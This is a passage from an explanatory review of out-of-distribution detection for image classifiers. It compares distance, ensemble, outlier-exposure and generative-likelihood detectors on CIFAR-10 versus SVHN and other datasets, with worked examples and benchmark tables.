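Sun and colleagues report that plain nearest-neighbour distance in an ordinary classifier's features works poorly, and that normalisation, which divides each feature vector by its length, is one key to making it work. Normalisation turns (3, 4) and (6, 8) into the same point, (0.6, 0.8), so this detector discards the overall size of the features. Because the logits are weighted sums of the features, that size is close to the information the energy score was designed to keep, yet both methods appear to be useful.

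The distance to the k-th neighbour can be computed without assuming a shape for the classes or inverting a matrix. However, the detector must keep all the training features and search them for every new image, though modern software does the search in milliseconds. To set a threshold for this score, *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) computes the distance from each of a set of familiar reference images to its k-th neighbour and sorts the results. For a false-alarm rate of 5% on 1,000 reference images, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance, and the detector flags any image with a larger one.

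### When the presumptions fail

Uncertainty about a point's class can be completely unrelated to the point's distance from the training data. Tajwar and colleagues built two small datasets of points on a plane to show this. In both, a linear classifier and a nearest-neighbour classifier label every familiar test point correctly.

In one dataset, the foreign points lie far from both the familiar points and the line that separates the classes. A linear classifier's confidence grows with distance from that line, so it is more confident about every foreign point than about any familiar one. As a result, MSP gets an AUROC of 0%, while the distance to the nearest training point gets 100%. Energy and the maximum logit would probably fail here too, since the classifier's winning logit also tends to grow with distance from the line.

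In the other dataset, the familiar classes are spread out, and the foreign points sit close to the dividing line, next to a few stray familiar points. The classifier has the lowest confidence on the foreign points, so MSP gets 100%. The distance score gets 32.5%, worse than guessing, because the foreign points have closer neighbours than many familiar points do.

Tajwar and colleagues designed these datasets to produce the failures, so the results don't show how often such failures occur with real images. They do show that an accurate classifier does not guarantee that either kind of score will work. Li and colleagues go further and argue that both kinds of score measure the wrong thing.

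### Deep ensembles

If a single network can be confidently wrong about a foreign image, several networks trained separately may at least be wrong in different ways. In the deep ensembles of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, the probability of class i is the average over M networks:

pᵢ = (1/M) Σₘ pᵢ⁽ᵐ⁾

They recommend M = 5. Apart from their random starting settings, the networks differ only in the order in which they see the training images. Giving each network its own random sample of the data, as is common with other kinds of ensemble, made the results worse, perhaps because such a sample contains only about 63% of the distinct images. The OOD score is then the entropy of the averaged probabilities,

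OOD score = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

or simply the negative of the highest averaged probability, as in MSP.

Suppose one network gives an out-of-distribution image 98% for cat, 1% for dog and 1% for truck, and another gives it 1% for cat, 98% for dog and 1% for truck. Maximum softmax probability (MSP) would treat the image as in-distribution on either network. Averaging the two outputs gives 49.5% for cat, 49.5% for dog and 1% for truck, which lowers the highest probability from 98% to 49.5%.

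Two networks that both gave 49.5%, 49.5% and 1%, as they might for a blurry but ordinary picture of a cat or a dog, would have the same average and entropy as the pair that disagrees. To tell the cases apart, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also define a disagreement measure. It adds up how far each network's probabilities are from the average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The result is 1.26 for the pair that disagrees and 0 for the pair that agrees.

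An ensemble helps detect unfamiliar inputs only if its networks make different predictions for them. When Lakshminarayanan and colleagues trained an ensemble on handwritten digits and tested it on letters, the networks' predictions differed least for the letter "I", which looks like a 1. Five networks that have learned the same shapes can all make the same mistake, and training and running them takes five times as much computation as a single network.

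### Outlier exposure

Outlier exposure does not wait for the classifier to be unsure of foreign images, but trains it to be. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich take a trained classifier and continue training it on two streams of images at once, the familiar ones with their labels and a large collection of outliers without any. The loss has a part for each:

Loss = average over familiar images of (−log p_y) + λ · average over outliers of (−(1/K) Σᵢ log pᵢ)

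The left-hand term is the usual loss, where p_y is the probability of the correct class. The right-hand term is the cross-entropy between an even spread over the K classes and the network's probabilities. With ten classes, it is lowest, at log 10 ≈ 2.30, when every class gets 10%. If the network gives an outlier 91% for frog and 1% for each of the other nine classes, this term is 4.15, and training lowers it by pushing the probabilities towards an even spread. The weight λ is 0.5 for images. After ten passes of this extra training, the OOD score is again MSP.

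For CIFAR-10, the outliers come from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from, with the CIFAR images removed. Because the outliers have the same format and origin as the CIFAR-10 images, the network probably has to distinguish them largely by their content. The variety of the outliers also seems to matter. When Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used images distorted with noise as outliers, the network quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything else. But when they used natural photographs, a classifier of house numbers learned to detect emojis and letters from street signs.

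Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what this training aims at. Let q be the probability that an image is familiar and not an outlier of the kind used in training, and let m be the probability of the likeliest class, given that the image is familiar. With unlimited data and perfect training, the network's top probability would be

MSP = q · (m − 1/K) + 1/K

The score therefore depends on both how likely the image is to be familiar and how easy it is to classify. Suppose there are ten classes. An image that is certainly familiar but could equally be a cat or a dog has q = 1 and m = 0.5, so its top probability is 0.5. An image that has an even chance of being an outlier but would clearly be a ship if it were familiar has q = 0.5 and m = 1, so its top probability is 0.55. The detector treats the second image as more familiar.

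Liu and colleagues use energy in a version of the same training, penalising familiar images whose energy is above one limit and outliers whose energy is below another. Bitterwolf and colleagues show that under the same ideal conditions the energy score depends on q alone, so it would rank the ambiguous pet ahead of the doubtful ship. In either version, q compares familiar images only with the outliers used in training. A house number gets a low q only if the network treats it like those outliers, and neither loss function guarantees that.

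## What separates house numbers from CIFAR-10 images besides their content?

A cropped house number is mostly a few broad strokes on a fairly plain surface, while a CIFAR-10 photograph of a frog among leaves is full of fine detail. A detector could reach a high AUROC on the SVHN test by responding to that difference alone. Ahmed and Courville (2020) make this criticism of the usual CIFAR-10 tests in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, writing that when the foreign images are noise, scenes or numbers, "low-level image statistics are sufficient to tell them apart". These statistics include average colour, contrast and edge density, which a program can compute without recognising anything in the picture.

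### Detectors without a network

An appendix to the 2019 preprint of the paper supports the claim with a deliberately crude detector that uses no neural network and no classes. Ahmed and Courville fitted a mixture of three Gaussian distributions to CIFAR-10's pixel values, one colour channel at a time, and scored each new image by how probable its pixel values were.

They report average precision instead of AUROC. Precision is the share of flagged images that are foreign, and average precision averages that share over thresholds as the detector catches more of the foreign images. A perfect detector scores 100%, while one that guesses scores the share of foreign images in the test, which is 50% when the two groups are equally large.

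| Foreign images | Average precision of the pixel mixture |
|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.84% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.03% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.06% |
| LSUN, resized | 99.77% |
| iSUN | 99.21% |

This is close to what published methods achieved at the time on every set except cropped LSUN, where most images are patches of nearly uniform colour and texture. On that set, an even simpler measurement, the total strength of the edges in an image, gives an average precision of about 87.5%.

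SVHN is not in the table, so the appendix supports the claim about house numbers only by analogy. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) tested SVHN directly in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*. They compressed each image without discarding any information and recorded the file size. Plainer images produce smaller files. Flagging the largest files gave an AUROC of 7.7% on SVHN, so flagging the smallest gives 92.3%. MSP scored 89.9% and 91.9% in the two experiments described earlier.

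File size alone is thus about as good as the standard baseline on this test. The comparison slightly favors file size, because using it requires knowing beforehand that the out-of-distribution images will be simple. The same rule scores 45.2% on TinyImageNet and 0% on random noise, which hardly compresses.

### Which differences should raise an alarm?

Ahmed and Courville also object that these tests reward the wrong behaviour. They think a detector should flag a change in what matters for the task, such as the identity of an object, and tolerate changes in the camera or the image compression. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a program that classifies scenes, but a program that recognises objects should still recognise the bed. They argue that the second program would be biased if the kitchen made it less certain.

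By this standard, a detector that responds to smoothness wrongly accepts an unknown animal photographed in the usual way and wrongly flags an ordinary dog in front of a white wall. The SVHN test exposes neither mistake, because its out-of-distribution images are all digits and its in-distribution images are all ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs.

Zhang and colleagues built a test, which they call full-spectrum detection, that adds images of known classes that differ from the training images. These include corrupted pictures, pictures in other styles and newly collected ones. The detector has to accept all of them and still flag new classes. They found this a significant challenge for every current approach. The test uses ImageNet, so it does not measure how CIFAR-10 detectors perform.

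### Holding out one class at a time

Ahmed and Courville recommend testing within CIFAR-10 instead. They train a classifier on nine of the ten classes, then test it on all ten, treating the class they left out as out-of-distribution. They repeat this, leaving out each class in turn. All the images come from the same collection and went through the same processing, so most of the cues that separate one dataset from another are absent.

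The test set has 1,000 foreign images among 10,000, so a detector that guesses has an average precision of about 10%. These are the averages over the ten classes:

| Detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Pixel mixture | 11.17% |
| MSP | 34.92% |
| ODIN | 36.63% |
| MSP, with rotation training | 40.22% |
| ODIN, with rotation training | 41.56% |

The pixel mixture, which was nearly perfect on the resized datasets, drops almost to chance. MSP and ODIN stay well above chance, so a classifier's outputs do carry information about content that pixel values lack. They are still poor detectors here, although the classifiers label about 96% of the known images correctly. Results also vary a lot between classes. MSP reaches 49.11% when deer are missing and only 14.13% when automobiles are, perhaps because the classifier is happy to call a car a truck. (None of these percentages can be set beside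 an AUROC, because average precision depends on how rare the foreign images are.)

In rotation training, the network also learns to predict how far an image has been turned. Ahmed and Courville expected this to make the network rely more on an object's overall shape than on its texture, and with cats held out it raised MSP's average precision from 38.06% to 53.12%. By contrast, covering a square near the centre of each training image raised classification accuracy slightly, from 96.03% to 96.27%, while average precision fell from 34.92% to 34.41%. They take this as a warning that a classifier can become more accurate without learning to represent objects better. They may be right, but the half-point drop in average precision is within the variation between their runs.

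Holding out a class does not remove every incidental cue. When Ahmed and Courville built similar tests from ImageNet, they noticed that ringneck snakes, which are small, mostly appear in people's hands, and race cars mostly appear on race tracks. A detector could respond to the hand and still be scored as having detected the snake. They want every class held out in turn partly because a single fixed choice might happen to favour detectors that rely on such cues.

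They see some value in tests between datasets. Such tests may serve as a "very preliminary" check of reliability and can reveal odd behaviour in a model, as in their example from CIFAR-10 and SVHN.

### A model that rates house numbers as more probable

Generative models learn the probability density of images, so one trained on CIFAR-10 could serve as a detector by flagging images with low density. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, by Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, tested this with three kinds of model. Most of the results come from Glow, which uses reversible steps to convert an image into numbers that should follow a simple Gaussian distribution. Because the steps are reversible, Glow can compute the image's density exactly.

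An image of 32×32 pixels in three colours consists of 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually convert its density into bits per dimension:

bits per dimension = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072

A lower figure means a more probable image. Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CIFAR-10 and found these averages:

| Images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, training set | 3.386 |
| CIFAR-10, test set | 3.464 |
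| SVHN, test set | 2.389 |
| Uniform grey | 0.589 |
| Random noise | 15.773 |

The model assigns higher likelihoods to house numbers than to the kind of photograph it was trained on. The gap is 1.075 bits per dimension, which adds up to about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 dimensions. A typical house number thus has a density some 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a typical CIFAR-10 photograph. For comparison, a Glow trained on SVHN itself gives SVHN's test digits 2.057 bits per dimension. The whole histogram of SVHN likelihoods is shifted towards higher values, so a few odd images do not cause the gap.

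The reversal occurs in one direction only. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on SVHN and tested it on CIFAR-10, it assigned lower likelihoods to the photographs than to the digits, as it should. They show this in a histogram and give no average.

They found the reversal in every type of model they trained on CIFAR-10, including a PixelCNN, which predicts an image pixel by pixel, and a variational autoencoder, which compresses images and reconstructs them. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained Glows left the gap almost unchanged. Stopping the training early would not have helped, because CIFAR-10 never had the higher likelihood at any point during training. Glows trained on celebrity faces or on ImageNet also assigned higher likelihoods to house numbers. Serrà and colleagues later measured an AUROC of 8.3% for this kind of detector on SVHN, with both Glow and PixelCNN++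 (an improved PixelCNN).

SVHN's test digits seem to be easier than its training digits, which may contribute to the high likelihoods they receive from models trained on CIFAR-10. When Xiao and colleagues trained generative models on SVHN's training digits, the models assigned higher likelihoods to the test digits than to the training digits. This stopped happening when the two sets were mixed and split again at random. But this difference is within SVHN, so it doesn't explain why a model trained on animals and vehicles would assign higher likelihoods to digits.

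### The explanation from means and variances

Glow's log density is the sum of two terms:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

Here f is the reversible conversion, p_z is the simple Gaussian density of the converted image, and the last term, called the volume term, measures how much f stretches the space around x. Nalisnick and colleagues looked at the two terms separately. House numbers scored slightly lower than photographs on the Gaussian term, as they should, but much higher on the volume term. To test whether the volume term was responsible for the house numbers' higher overall scores, they trained a version of Glow that stretches space equally for every image, which makes the volume term constant. House numbers still scored higher than photographs overall.

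This simpler version allows an approximate calculation. Suppose CIFAR-10 and SVHN have the same average image, x₀. Expanding the log density around x₀ to second order and subtracting the averages for the two datasets leaves

average log p on SVHN − average log p on CIFAR-10 ≈ ½ Tr[H (Σ_SVHN − Σ_CIFAR)]

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of the log density at x₀, each Σ is the covariance matrix of a dataset's pixel values, and Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. The relevant second derivatives are negative, because the Gaussian density falls away from its peak. The dataset with the smaller variance therefore gets the higher likelihood.

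SVHN has the smaller variance in all three colour channels. Added up over the 1,024 pixel positions, with pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, the variances are:

| Channel | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 61.9 | 12.3 |
| 2 | 52.7 | 59.2 | 6.5 |
| 3 | 53.6 | 68.1 | 14.5 |

The predicted gap is then

(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / 2σ²

where the three α values come from the trained weights and σ² is the variance of the simple Gaussian. No square is negative, so whatever weights the training arrives at, the formula never puts CIFAR-10 ahead. This fits the finding that neither ensembles nor early stopping helped. Nalisnick and colleagues conclude that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10, with roughly the same mean and a smaller variance. They also checked a prediction: moving the pixel values of an image towards mid-grey shrinks the variance, so it should raise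 the likelihood. It did, for both datasets.

They call the approximation crude. It is accurate only near x₀ and treats pixels as uncorrelated, and the average images of the two datasets are similar but not identical. The formula also applies only to the constant-volume Glow, so using variance to explain the other models' results is an extrapolation.

### The same effect with a perfect model

One might suspect that the generative models had simply learned CIFAR-10 badly. A case with no learning at all shows that the effect does not need a bad model. Let the familiar data consist of 3,072 independent numbers, each from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the model be exactly that distribution. The log density of a point x is

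log p(x) = −(3,072/2) · log 2π − ½‖x‖²

The first term is the same for every point, so only the squared length ‖x‖² matters. For familiar data, it averages 3,072 × 1 = 3,072, which contributes −1,536 to the log-likelihood. For foreign data from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 0.25, it averages 3,072 × 0.25 = 768, which contributes −384. The foreign data's log-likelihood is therefore 1,152 nats higher on average (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits).

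The log-likelihood has a standard deviation of about 39 nats for the familiar points and about 10 nats for the foreign points, which is too small for the two groups to overlap in practice. A detector that flags low likelihood therefore has an AUROC of essentially 0%.

The density of the familiar distribution is highest at the centre, but nearly all familiar points lie at a distance of about 55, the square root of 3,072, because there is far more volume further out. The foreign points lie at about 28, where the density is higher but familiar points almost never fall. A detector that flagged any unusual distance from the centre, short or long, would separate the two groups perfectly.

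Serrà and colleagues tried flagging images whose likelihood is far from the CIFAR-10 average in either direction. With Glow, this raised the AUROC on SVHN from 8.3% to 84.5%. But the AUROC on celebrity photographs was 45.8%, because their likelihoods are too close to those of CIFAR-10 images.

### Correcting for complexity

Variance probably does not fully explain the likelihoods of real images. Serrà and colleagues computed likelihoods for a dozen datasets under models trained on CIFAR-10. Images of a single colour ranked highest, followed by three greyscale datasets of characters, digits and clothing on plain black backgrounds, then SVHN, then CIFAR-10 itself. Colourful traffic signs ranked near the bottom and random noise last. The greyscale images rank high because they are simple, not because they are close to CIFAR-10's average colour, which is far from black. Across all the datasets,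 likelihood and compressed file size had a correlation between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and the compressor.

They also started from random noise and averaged it over larger and larger blocks, until a single block covered the whole image. The likelihood rose at every step. But this experiment cannot show whether lower complexity or lower variance caused the rise, because averaging noise over blocks reduces both.

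*Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports that a PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10 predicted the next pixel more accurately on SVHN than on CIFAR-10 and spread its probability less widely around those predictions, both of which raise the likelihood. In a smooth image, the next pixel usually resembles its neighbours, so a model can predict it well without having been trained on digits.

Serrà and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the compressed size L(x), also in bits per dimension, from the model's figure:

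OOD score = −log₂ p(x) / 3,072 − L(x)

In an invented example, a photograph takes 3.5 bits per dimension under the CIFAR-10 model and 4.5 with the compressor, while a house number takes 2.4 and 2.8. Subtracting the compressor's figure from the model's gives scores of −1.0 and −0.4, so the house number now counts as less familiar. The score measures how much better the CIFAR-10 model does than the compressor, which acts as a general-purpose model of images. That advantage should be largest on the kind of image the CIFAR-10 model was trained on.

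These are the AUROCs on SVHN:

| Score | Glow | PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|
| Low likelihood | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Large file, no model | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| Likelihood far from average | 84.5% | 83.2% |
| Likelihood corrected for file size | 95.0% | 92.9% |

The top two rows are nearly equal and the correlation is high, which suggests that the raw likelihood mostly measured complexity. The improvement on SVHN in the bottom row is weak evidence by itself that the corrected score detects anything else, because flagging small files gets 92.3% without a model. The corrected score also separates random noise from CIFAR-10 perfectly, which is stronger evidence because the small-file rule fails completely there. The result also depends on the compressor. With Glow, the AUROC on SVHN was 78.7% using PNG and 97.4% using JPEG2000.

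### Correcting with a second model

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, developed a similar correction while working on a genetics problem. They wanted to recognise DNA from unknown bacteria and found that the likelihood of a sequence depended heavily on its share of the letters G and C, a general property that does little to identify the species. They suspected a similar effect in images and divided each input into "background" and "semantic" parts.

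Their method trains two models of the same design. One learns from ordinary CIFAR-10 images and the other from copies in which a random selection of pixel values has been replaced, typically 10% to 20% of them. The damage should destroy the objects but leave the general statistics. The score is

LLR(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

where p₀ is the model of the damaged images. If both models capture the background equally well, its contribution cancels and the difference reflects the semantic part. A low value marks an image as foreign. On SVHN, the AUROC rose from 9.5% to 93.1%. Ren and colleagues chose the settings using greyscale versions of CIFAR-10 images, so they did not fit the method to house numbers.

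The explanation is best supported for greyscale images. In a model trained on pictures of clothing, the likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with the number of black background pixels. Pixel-by-pixel maps showed that the likelihood depended mostly on the background, while the likelihood ratio depended mostly on the object. It is less clear what counts as background in a CIFAR-10 photograph.

The 93.1% figure may also be fragile. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran the published code with the published settings and got a significantly different AUROC on SVHN. They also trained a network to tell CIFAR-10 images from damaged copies. In theory this network estimates the same ratio, but its AUROC was only 55.1%.

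*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models* (2021) comes closer to a controlled experiment by changing only the brightness of the SVHN digits. One detector, a likelihood ratio whose second model uses blurred images, had an AUROC of 99.5% at a fifth of normal brightness, 94.7% at normal brightness and 31.2% at 1.8 times normal. Its good score on ordinary SVHN therefore depends on how bright the house numbers are. Other detectors varied much less, and one stayed between 94.4% and 99.3%.

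For generative models, there is strong evidence that the SVHN test measures how they handle simple images. Two corrections that use no information about digits or animals raise the AUROC from below 10% to above 90%.

### Traces of resizing

Image processing can also introduce differences. For years researchers used the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet images that Liang and colleagues prepared. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) released "fixed" versions of both sets as a harder test. According to *Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Class Labels* (Cohen, Abutbul and Hoshen, 2021), the older LSUN images contain artefacts that more careful downscaling avoids.

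Cohen and colleagues list AUROCs on both versions of LSUN for three detectors that learn from unlabelled CIFAR-10 images. Rot and GOAD train a network to recognise how an image has been transformed. CSI, from Tack and colleagues, trains a network to match altered copies of the same image and to tell rotated copies from the original.

| Detector | Older LSUN | Fixed LSUN |
|---|---|---|
| Rot | 92.8% | 81.6% |
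| GOAD | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| CSI | 97.5% | 90.3% |

For CSI, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 2.5% on the resized set to 9.7% on the fixed one. Both versions show scenes, so the increase suggests that part of CSI's success on the resized set came from the processing. The artefacts may also help to explain why Ahmed and Courville's pixel mixture was almost perfect on the resized sets, although these papers don't report that experiment on the fixed sets.

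SVHN doesn't have this problem, but its images were also processed. Its makers had already resized the digits, and CIFAR-10's images reached the same size through a different process.

### Do classifier-based detectors use these cues?

As shown above, simple cues are enough to separate SVHN from CIFAR-10, but a particular detector may not rely on them.

Some evidence suggests that classifiers do not merely track complexity. In the 2017 experiment by Lee and colleagues, an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier flagged almost equal shares of house numbers and TinyImageNet pictures. A detector that flagged small files would have flagged very different shares of the two. The results with held-out classes also show that MSP can detect differences in content when the pixel mixture detects almost nothing. But a detector that can use content may still rely on easier cues when they are available.

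The most useful evidence comes from Yoon, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers*. They took detectors that are almost indistinguishable on SVHN and altered the house numbers in ways that leave the digits intact. One set of alterations changes brightness, contrast, saturation and hue. Another rotates, shifts, scales and shears the image. For each house number, a search program tries many combinations and keeps the version that the detector rates as most familiar. As a comparison, they also searched for tiny changes to individual pixels. The AUROCs for three of the detectors were:

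| Detector | Original SVHN | Worst colours | Worst geometry | Worst pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 99.3% | 48.4% | 74.7% | 58.1% |
| Outlier exposure | 99.7% | 95.3% | 75.1% | 56.6% |
| CSI | 99.8% | 99.2% | 94.0% | 63.0% |

The detectors differ by half a percentage point on the original images and by 51 points under the worst colours. Adjusting the colours can make the Mahalanobis detector miss almost any house number, so its 99.3% score depends at least partly on how SVHN's images are coloured and lit. CSI's score hardly changes, even with colours chosen to lower it as much as possible, so its success on SVHN cannot depend much on brightness or hue. It could still depend on smoothness, which these colour changes mostly preserve.

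A drop under this kind of search is harder to interpret than no drop, because Yoon and colleagues report the worst version of each house number rather than a typical one. A detector that uses both colour and content could fail on that version and still do well on most naturally occurring variations. The pixel noise illustrates the difficulty, since it badly hurts all three detectors while leaving both the digit and its general appearance almost unchanged.

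Yoon and colleagues vary the appearance of SVHN images while keeping their content. Ahmed and Courville change the content and hold the general appearance roughly constant, but they use images of animals and vehicles instead of digits. A more direct test of the SVHN result would adjust the house-number images to match CIFAR-10 in colour, contrast and compressed size, then measure how much each detector's AUROC changed.

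## Does success on SVHN carry over to other unfamiliar images?

Few deployed classifiers will have to process many cropped images of house numbers, so an SVHN score is useful mainly for predicting how well a detector will handle other unfamiliar images. That prediction can be wrong. A detector that scores 95% on SVHN may score much lower on other images, and when two detectors are compared, their ranking may reverse.

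### A benchmark with six foreign datasets

Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 benchmark in OpenOOD v1.5 uses six foreign datasets instead of one. The near-OOD group contains CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, which mostly show animals and objects. The far-OOD group contains SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, the surface patterns of Textures, and the scenes of Places365. Most of the foreign datasets in earlier papers would belong to the far group, so researchers had paid less attention to near-OOD detection.

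Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 TinyImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. They tuned detectors with adjustable settings on 1,000 TinyImageNet images from 20 categories excluded from the test. Methods that train on outliers used images from 597 ImageNet classes that are also absent from the test. The researchers trained each method three times and reported the AUROC averaged over the runs and over the datasets in a group.

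| Detector | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 84.2% | 89.7% |
| Energy | 87.6% | 91.2% |
| MSP | 88.0% | 90.7% |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 90.6% | 93.0% |
| Rotation prediction | 92.7% | 96.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 94.8% | 96.0% |

All six detectors do worse on the near group, but only by 1 to 6 points. Their ranking also changes slightly. Energy scores higher than MSP on the far group and lower on the near group, though both margins are about as large as the variation between training runs. Rotation prediction, a form of rotation training that also uses the rotation output in the score, scores higher than outlier exposure on the far group and two points lower on the near group, and both margins are well above that variation. Zhang and colleagues find that training on outliers helps mainly when the test images resemble the training outliers, and here both the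 outliers and TinyImageNet come from ImageNet.

SVHN makes up only a quarter of each average in the far-OOD column, so these averages don't show how well a detector does on SVHN alone. A detector can be nearly perfect on digits and noticeably worse on scenes.

The table omits a more worrying case, a detector that combines Mahalanobis distances from several layers. Lee and colleagues reached 99.1% on SVHN with it in 2018, but OpenOOD's multi-layer version averages 73.9% on the far group and 60.4% on the near group, among the worst results in the benchmark. The drop also reflects differences in setup. Lee and colleagues used SVHN images to help choose their detector's settings, whereas OpenOOD tunes on TinyImageNet, and the networks differ too. Even so, the method's SVHN score would have been a very poor guide to its performance under OpenOOD's conditions.

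### SVHN beside other datasets

Tajwar and colleagues report SVHN separately. They trained a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 and gave the detectors no foreign images for tuning. These are the AUROCs for three detectors:

| Foreign images | MSP | ODIN | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 95.0% | 95.7% | 95.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 93.2% | 94.1% | 94.9% |
| TinyImageNet | 90.0% | 90.4% | 93.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | 86.7% | 85.6% | 89.7% |
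| CelebA (celebrity faces) | 74.3% | 67.6% | 76.0% |

SVHN is the easiest of the five datasets for every detector. With MSP, the share of wrongly ordered pairs rises from 5% on SVHN to 26% on faces. The three detectors are within a point of each other on SVHN but more than eight points apart on faces, and ODIN drops from first to last. The LSUN and TinyImageNet figures may make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because Tajwar and colleagues used the older shrunken versions of those datasets, which contain resizing artefacts.

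The result for faces is odd. CIFAR-10 has no people, so a face should be about as unfamiliar in content as a street scene. Perhaps the network responds to a face against a blurred background much as it does to a close-up of a cat or dog, but Tajwar and colleagues do not investigate. Someone sorting these datasets into near and far by their descriptions would probably not have guessed that faces would be the hardest to detect.

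The order of difficulty can even reverse. When Tajwar and colleagues trained on only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 images, classification accuracy fell from 95.8% to 82.2%, and MSP's AUROC on SVHN fell from 95.0% to 60.5%. Its AUROC fell only to 77.8% on CIFAR-100 and rose slightly, to 75.4%, on faces. SVHN became the hardest of the five datasets for MSP but was still the easiest for Mahalanobis distance, at 89.7%. How easy SVHN is to detect therefore depends on the classifier and the detector as well as on the images.

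OpenOOD has a similar case when CIFAR-100 is the familiar dataset. CIFAR-10 then moves into the near group, and the far group stays the same. MSP scores 80.3% on the near group and 77.8% on the far group, even though the far group is supposed to be easier.

*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, by Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), tests more directly whether distance makes detection easier, using DNA instead of images. The familiar data are sequences from ten classes of bacteria discovered before 2011, and the foreign data come from 60 classes discovered after 2016. For each foreign class, Fort and colleagues computed the genetic distance to the closest familiar class and compared it with the AUROC. With an ordinary convolutional network, genetic distance explained none of the variation in AUROC when the detector used Mahalanobis distance, and 12% when it used MSP.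 The relationship was stronger with a transformer (a newer kind of network) that had first learned to fill in missing letters of DNA. So a weak detector may not detect distant inputs any better than close ones.

### Which detector wins depends on the data

Tajwar and colleagues compared detectors on 16 pairs of datasets, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN in turn as the familiar dataset. They left out pairs that share many classes, such as CIFAR-10 and STL-10, which have nine of their ten classes in common. No detector performed best on all 16 pairs.

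That conclusion is correct, but it makes the results sound less consistent than they are. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs and ODIN on 12, so always choosing it would usually have worked well. Both of its losses to MSP came when CIFAR-100 was the familiar dataset and the unfamiliar images were ordinary photographs of animals and vehicles, from CIFAR-10 or STL-10. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, it beat MSP by a tenth of a point, and that result is almost no guide to how the two methods compare on other pairs.

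The amount of training data also matters. With a tenth of the training images, Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on only 7 pairs and ODIN on 3. Tajwar and colleagues attribute this to the covariance matrix, which takes a lot of data to estimate.

The differences are larger between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. ASH is a post-hoc detector that discards most of a late layer's activations and simplifies the rest. In OpenOOD's results for the full ImageNet, it has the highest scores of any post-hoc method, with 78.2% on near-OOD and 95.7% on far-OOD. On CIFAR-10 it scores 75.3% and 78.5%, more than 12 points below MSP on both groups. The k-th nearest neighbour method, by contrast, has the best near-OOD score of the post-hoc methods on CIFAR-10 but scores five points below MSP on ImageNet's near group.

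### The two toy datasets by hand

The toy datasets mentioned earlier, on which MSP and a distance score swap places, are small enough to check with a pencil.

In the first, the two familiar classes are centred on (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the foreign points on (6.5, 6.5). Each cluster has a standard deviation of 0.5 in both directions. The line halfway between the two classes passes through (−6, −6). Each class centre is 5.7 units from this line, and the foreign centre is 17.7 units from it, about three times as far.

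In a linear classifier with two classes, the gap between the logits grows in proportion to the distance from the line between the classes. Suppose training gives a point at a class centre a top probability of 95%, which takes a gap of 2.94. The gap at the foreign centre is then 2.94 × 17.7 / 5.7, or about 9, which gives a top probability of 99.99%. MSP is therefore higher for the foreign points than for the familiar ones, and its AUROC is 0%. The distance score has an AUROC of 100%, because the foreign centre is 12 units from the nearer class, while a familiar test point usually has a training point within a fraction of a unit.

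In the second dataset, the familiar points are spread out. The first class has nine points spaced evenly around a circle of radius 2.5 centred on (−5, −5), plus six strays near (−0.8, −0.8). The second class has 15 points around a circle of the same size centred on (8, 8). The foreign points are clustered around (0, 0), beside the strays.

The dividing line has to pass between the strays and the second circle, whose closest edge is near (6.2, 6.2). A line halfway between them crosses the diagonal at about (2.7, 2.7). This line is 3.8 units from the foreign centre and about 5 units from the closest familiar points on either side, so the classifier is least confident about the foreign points, and MSP scores 100%.

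The distance score uses a random half of the familiar points as its training set. A foreign point is typically about 1.1 units from the middle of the strays. Neighbouring points on the first circle are 1.7 units apart, so a test point there is at least 1.7 units from every training point and ranks as stranger than most of the foreign points. Some familiar test points do have close neighbours, especially among the strays, so the AUROC is 32.5% rather than zero.

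This failure is partly due to the choice of distance. Tajwar and colleagues also averaged the squared distances to all the training points in each class and took the smaller of the two averages. A few stray points hardly affect an average, and the AUROC on the same data was 100%. Averaging over both classes together gave an AUROC of 0%, because the foreign points lie between the classes and so have a low average distance to the training points as a whole. Distance-based detectors can therefore differ in which images they miss.

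### From house numbers to chest X-rays

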